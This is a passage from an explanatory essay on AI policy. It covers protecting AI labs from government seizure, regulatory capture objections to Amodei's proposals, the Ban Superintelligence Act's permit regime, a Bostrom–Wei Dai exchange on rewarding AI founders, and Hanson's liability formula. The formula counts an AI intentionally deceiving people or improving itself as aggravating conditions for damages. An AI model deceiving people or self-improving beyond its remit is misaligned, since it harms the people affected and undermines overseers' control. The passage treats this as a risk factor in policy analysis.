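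Written findings and time limits would make these powers harder to misuse than the June export order, which had no clear process or end date. But a government could still threaten to suspend a model unless the company agreed to something unrelated to safety. Courts would need to be able to review an order quickly, and the law should forbid officials from demanding military access in exchange for lifting it.

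David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture means that an industry gets the government to write rules that serve it. The concern is reasonable, because established labs can afford evaluators and paperwork more easily than new competitors. If the rules drove out smaller labs, they could also make seizure more attractive, because the government would have fewer suppliers to choose from.

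However, some of Amodei's proposals would heavily burden the leading labs. A waiting period would slow the labs with the strongest models, and a power to block training could stop Anthropic's own work. A company that wanted only an advantage over its rivals would take a large risk by giving this power to a government that had tried to blacklist it. Reserving the most expensive duties for the largest developers, as the FRONTIER Act does, would reduce the harm to competition.

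Regulation can also go far enough to resemble seizure. After Democrats won control of Congress in November, Wilkins (2026) reported in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that support was growing for the Ban Superintelligence Act. The bill would require labs to get permits for advanced AI work and to give a new AI department complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure. The department's secretary would decide what counted as advanced, and the worst offenders could get 20 years in prison.

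The bill would allow appropriation if officials could use this access to copy a lab's weights for other government work. The lab might then have trouble claiming compensation under *Monsanto*, because it would have accepted the permit knowing the terms. A law that protects labs from takeover therefore needs to limit what inspectors may copy and how the government may use the copies.

### Rewarding those who raised the risk

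Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, objects that Bostrom's model would legitimise giving the founders and early investors of AI companies enormous profits and extra influence over the future. He thinks these people have made human extinction more likely. Dai turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic when it was worth about $1 billion, because he did not want to encourage another AI lab.

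Bostrom replied that rewards elsewhere in the economy also depend little on whether someone has raised or lowered this risk. He thinks there should be a presumption against retroactively confiscating wealth from people who invested under existing rules, and that moral praise or blame may be a better response to their conduct. Under his model, governments could still raise taxes, for example by adding 10 percentage points to the rate on incomes or capital gains above $1 trillion, but taxes close to 100 percent would break the promise not to confiscate.

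This is a fair argument against taking back past gains, but Dai also worries about future incentives. A promise never to nationalize a company gives its current owners a new benefit, because it makes their shares more valuable. A government that declined to make the promise would not be confiscating anything.

The economist Robin Hanson has suggested a way to penalise future risks. Developers would pay extra damages if their AI caused harm under especially dangerous conditions:

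D = (M + H) × Fᴺ

D is the damages and H is the harm to victims. Lawmakers would choose M, a fixed addition, and F, a multiplier greater than 1. N is how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm, such as the AI improving itself or intentionally deceiving people. If F were 2 and three conditions contributed, the developer would owe eight times the sum of M and H.

Such a rule would be compatible with strong protection against seizure. But a company cannot pay for a disaster that costs more than its total assets, and nobody could collect damages after human extinction. Compulsory insurance could help with disasters that people survive. For the worst risks, the government would still need the power to stop dangerous training before a disaster happens, and it could limit protection from takeover to companies that accept this power.
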